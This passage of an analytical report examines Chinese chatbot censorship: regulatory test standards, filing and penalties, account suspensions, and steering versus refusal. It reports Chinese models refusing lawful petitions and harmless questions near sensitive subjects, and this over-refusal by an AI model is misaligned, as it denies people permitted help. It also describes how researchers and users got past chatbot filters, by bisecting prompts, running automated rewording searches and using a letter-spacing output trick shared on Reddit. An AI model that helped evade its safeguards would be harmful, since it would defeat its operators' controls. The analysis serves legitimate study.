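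The error messages did not show which passages had triggered Moonshot's filter, so the researchers found them by repeatedly splitting the prompt and testing the parts, which took 105 requests. The filter was also not fully consistent. It let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. A company that uses such a service to analyse long documents may therefore have a whole request blocked because of one paragraph, with no easy way to tell which one.

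## How much robustness a state needs

A state could require prevention, meaning that its controls fail if even one determined user obtains the withheld content. Or it could settle for friction, in which case the controls succeed if most people never try to get the content, even though some could. A restaurant whose chatbot knows a secret soup recipe needs prevention, because one guest who extracts the recipe can sell it to a competitor. If the owner only wants guests to stop asking about the soup, a chatbot that changes the subject may be enough.

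The chatbots in this field's main tests don't meet the standard of prevention. Ablove's team got past the filters on every blocked question they worked on, and Liu's automated search got answers to about three quarters of the requests that Chinese models had refused in English. Whether the chatbots create enough friction is harder to judge, because that depends on how many ordinary users try to get around the restrictions, which neither study measured.

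### Censorship as a small tax

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that Chinese internet censorship works mostly through friction, which she compares to a tax. Reaching a blocked site or finding a deleted post takes time, money or effort, and most people have too little interest in politics to put up with even a small inconvenience. People who care a great deal will put up with it and get through.

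Roberts thinks control can be effective despite these leaks. Punishing every reader would be expensive and cause resentment, while few people notice a missing search result. The government can reserve fear, the threat of punishment, for a smaller group such as journalists and activists. She also describes flooding, or burying unwanted information under other material. On a chatbot, a blocked answer is friction, a suspended account adds fear, and narrative steering resembles flooding.

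### Free access that students did not use

Chen and Yang tested the demand for uncensored information in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Over 18 months from late 2015, they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students free software for reaching sites blocked in China and left others without it as a control group. They also temporarily encouraged some of the students with the software to read foreign news, including through quizzes with rewards for answers they could find on blocked sites.

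Free access alone had almost no effect on what students knew about politics. Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Students who received the encouragement kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned more about censored events and became more critical of the government, but passed on only a little of what they read to other students. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained access to the uncensored internet.

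This is strong evidence for friction, because the researchers assigned access at random and made it free. But the quizzes raised the students' low demand, which suggests a weakness in friction, since an event that makes many people curious at once could have the same effect.

Chen and Yang's result applies only partly to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about 1989 has already shown more interest than a student who never opens a foreign newspaper. Rewording a question also takes seconds, with no software to install. These differences suggest that chatbot users would try harder to get around censorship than the students did, though only a small share of users may ask such questions.

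### What Chinese regulators test

A public chatbot in China needs approval before launch, and the company has to show that it meets a written standard. The first version was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology...*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

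Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, the rights of individuals and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The main numbers are the same in both versions:

| Material the company prepares | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
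| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | – | Updates at least once a week |

The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any other processing, so an output filter should not help a model pass.

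The political part of the test can be small. Each risk under core values needs at least 50 of the 2,000 questions, so subversion, national security and separatism together need only 150, or 7.5%. If a company included only the minimum, a model could fail all 150 and still score 92.5%. Such a model would fail the refusal test, where those three risks need at least 60 of the 500 questions, because answering all 60 would lower its refusal rate to 88%.

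In practice, companies seem to prepare far more. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the questions it would decline concerned political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the process.

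The 5% limit is meant to stop companies from refusing everything that sounds political. The test questions must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. But companies most likely write these questions themselves, as CEIAS points out, so a model can pass and still refuse many harmless questions close to a sensitive subject. The limit concerns the model's own refusals, so it may not count cases where DeepSeek's filter deletes a correct answer about who leads China.

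### Disguised and multi-turn prompts

Neither version of the standard requires a minimum number of disguised or multi-turn prompts, though a company can include them. The Standardization Administration of China suggests collecting questions that can make the model produce risky answers and using them to improve the model. It also requires providers to monitor input for adversarial attacks. An assessor checks this by reading the company's technical documents and monitoring records, without attempting an attack.

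A model could therefore pass the refusal test with weak defences against jailbreaks. Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe blocked nearly all plain harmful requests but only 40% of disguised ones. If it did about as well on the official questions as on Huawei's plain requests, it would easily pass.

Some developers do more than the standard requires. In 2024, Yu noted that DeepSeek had a group of 20 people writing safety tests, and that they varied the wording of their questions so that rephrasing would not trick the model.

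China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also applies pressure after launch. According to Batke and Edelson, purchasing records from 2020 show that the CAC hired a research institute to build a system that posts illicit material on commercial platforms and records how they respond. A similar system for chatbots could try thousands of rewordings, making the regulator a more persistent tester than almost any user. A company that feared such checks would want more robustness than friction requires.

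Official notices from 2026 do mention disguise. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), on the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI, commends the developer Zhipu for adding checks on conversations in which the user's intent reverses over several turns. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the second phase, Beijing's regulator had platforms get better at detecting new variants of banned content. Neither notice gives a success rate, and much of the campaign concerned pornography, impersonation and false information.

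### Registration and penalties in 2026

The registration rules apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that offers its own model must file with the CAC, while one that builds an app on someone else's approved model must register with a local office instead. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A year earlier, the totals were 611 and 306. With 133 new filings in September and October, officials probably have little time to attack each model by hand.

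The TC260 document allows companies to assess themselves or hire someone else to do it. If they assess themselves, their legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report, which makes particular people answerable for the result. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the newer standard. The editors of its English translation, at Georgetown University, doubt that the more demanding parts are easy to enforce while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

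The CAC's campaign began in April 2026, and its first phase looked for unfiled models and inadequate review systems, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). Xinhua reports that by July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The total does not show how many cases involved politics or jailbreaks.

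Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised several fines from 1 January 2026 (Library of Congress, 2026). In serious cases, a company that fails to stop the spread of banned information faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000), and the people directly responsible face up to 200,000 yuan, according to CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*. Authorities can also shut down the app or website (HSF Kramer). For a large technology company, losing a popular app would cost far more than the fine.

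These penalties are for failing to act, so a provider that removes an answer quickly, keeps records and reports the incident is in a better legal position than one that does nothing, even if a user has already read the answer. Judging imperfect output filters only by their leak rates therefore understates their usefulness to a company.

### Names, logs and suspensions

Chinese law requires online services to verify their users' identities, usually through a phone number linked to an identity document. A company that keeps serving unverified users risks having its business suspended or losing its licence, according to HSF Kramer. A person who tries a jailbreak on a Chinese service is therefore usually using an account that the authorities can trace.

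Providers can also suspend a user's account. The 2024 rules from TC260 called for measures such as suspending service after three banned inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set the number but requires it to announce the rule to users.

Suspensions matter because many jailbreaks depend on repetition. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, suspending the account after three attempts instead of allowing 64 cuts the user's overall chance from about 73% to about 6%. This assumes the service detects every failed attempt. A question disguised well enough to get past the input filter may not count as a banned input, so suspension works best against people who ask plainly or disguise their questions badly.

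The 2025 standard extends some of these controls to models that run on a phone or other device. The Standardization Administration of China requires these services to check the model's output against a keyword library, download new keywords when the device is online, and keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. This partly closes the gap in control when a model runs outside the provider's servers, but only for official products, not downloaded open weights.

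Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study of social media by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which found that platforms deciding whom to report to the government gave more weight to a user's influence and a post's spread than to the post's subject. A private chat has no audience, so by that measure most jailbreakers would attract little interest from the authorities until they published the answer.

Publishing AI-generated text is also risky. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025, *Wall Street Journal*) reports that such text must be labelled and traceable, which makes it easier to find and punish people who spread it. But users can easily remove a label from copied text, and retyping the answer removes any hidden marker.

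It is uncertain how much any of this deters people. The rules show what providers must do, but not how often they suspend accounts or whether users know about the risk.

### Why an official answer may work better than a refusal

Users who receive an official account instead of a refusal may be satisfied with it and have no reason to try a jailbreak. This could help a state even if the chatbot becomes no harder to jailbreak.

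The number of people who get a forbidden answer through a jailbreak depends on how many try and how often they succeed. As an invented example, suppose a million people ask a forbidden question and receive a refusal. If 2% of them try a jailbreak and 75% of those succeed, 15,000 people get the answer. Halving the success rate would cut that to 7,500. If the provider instead replaced the refusal with a believable official account, and only 0.5% of users tried to get past it, 3,750 would get the answer even with the success rate still at 75%.

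Batke and Edelson describe a general shift on older platforms from visible to hidden censorship. By 2012, Weibo had begun hiding some posts from everyone except their author, who believed the posts were public. In 2016, WeChat stopped telling users when it blocked a message, and some search engines removed the notices that results were missing.

The official test also gives companies a reason to steer rather than refuse in many cases, although they must still refuse the questions in the refusal bank. An answer that follows the approved account can pass the 90% test and does not count towards the 5% limit on refusals. The rise of steering in Alibaba's Qwen models is consistent with this incentive.

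There is some evidence that slanted AI text can change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants argued for that side more often, and their answers in a later survey also shifted towards it.

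That experiment did not involve a government, a Chinese chatbot or a subject people knew was censored. Chinese users who recognise the official line may discount it. The evidence that steering changes beliefs about Chinese politics or reduces attempts at evasion is therefore indirect. A good experiment would randomly give users either a refusal or an official answer to the same question, then record what they believed and whether they asked again, reworded the question or searched elsewhere.

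Steering also goes unnoticed only if it is subtle, and much of it isn't. When CEIAS asked Qwen about Taiwan's national cuisine, the answer began by saying that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Of 551 answers that the institute rated as substantially taken over by Chinese messaging, about 68% barely addressed the country in the question. A user who asks about Australian foreign policy and gets a paragraph on the Communist Party can see the political control as clearly as in a refusal.

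### The case against relying on friction

Friction can fail when the government blocks something people already use. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Roberts studied China's blocking of Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. Millions of users got software to evade the block. Many of them had shown no interest in politics, but the software also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and blocked Wikipedia pages, where some began to read about and discuss political subjects.

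Together with Chen and Yang's results, this suggests that people more readily tolerate the absence of information they never looked for than the loss of something they enjoy. If a chatbot suddenly refused questions it had answered the week before, or blocked ordinary homework about Chinese history, many users might learn to evade its filters. They could then use the same technique on questions they would not otherwise have asked.

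A bypass can also spread in less time than it takes to discover. Ablove's team worked to find the words that each filter blocked, but anyone can copy a finished prompt. The method of having DeepSeek put full stops between the letters in its answers reached Reddit within days of V3's release. Once instructions circulate, the effort that deterred most people may fall to a few seconds of typing.

The effect depends on how long the bypass lasts. A provider that sees the instructions can add their wording to its keyword list. Chen and Yang also found that even free, working access attracted little interest. Still, friction does little to protect the state in the first days of a crisis, when curiosity is high and the provider has not yet updated its filters.

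Companies have another reason to worry about rare failures, because a screenshot of one forbidden answer can reach the regulator and far more people than the original chat. Xinhua reports that the CAC opened a special channel for public complaints about AI during its 2026 campaign. One leaked answer might cause serious trouble for the company even if it does the state little harm, which pushes companies towards blocking too much.

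Companies lose customers if they block too much. Batke and Edelson cite research by Miller showing that Weibo sometimes disobeyed censorship instructions to keep users engaged. Woo reports that officials also want to avoid regulating so heavily that China falls behind in AI. So far, the commercial damage abroad seems limited. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others have built competitive models despite the restrictions. But foreign developers can run the open weights without the provider's filters, so their choices do not show how users inside China respond to filtering.

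Broad refusal also has a political downside, because a government can learn from complaints. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts examined posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. Censors concentrated on posts that could lead people to act together and left much harsh criticism of officials online. One explanation is that such criticism helps leaders find corrupt or incompetent local officials before anger grows.

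Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often refused to help with petitions about local policies, even when the petitions were lawful and peaceful. These refusals can keep petitions from reaching the officials who could fix the problem. According to ChinaFile, censorship on social media already makes it hard to judge what the public thinks.

Chat logs could replace some of the lost information. The provider still has the user's question after the model refuses it, and a government with access to the logs could count how many people in a city asked for help with the same grievance. But people who expect a refusal or a suspension may stop asking, and then their complaints won't appear in the logs either.
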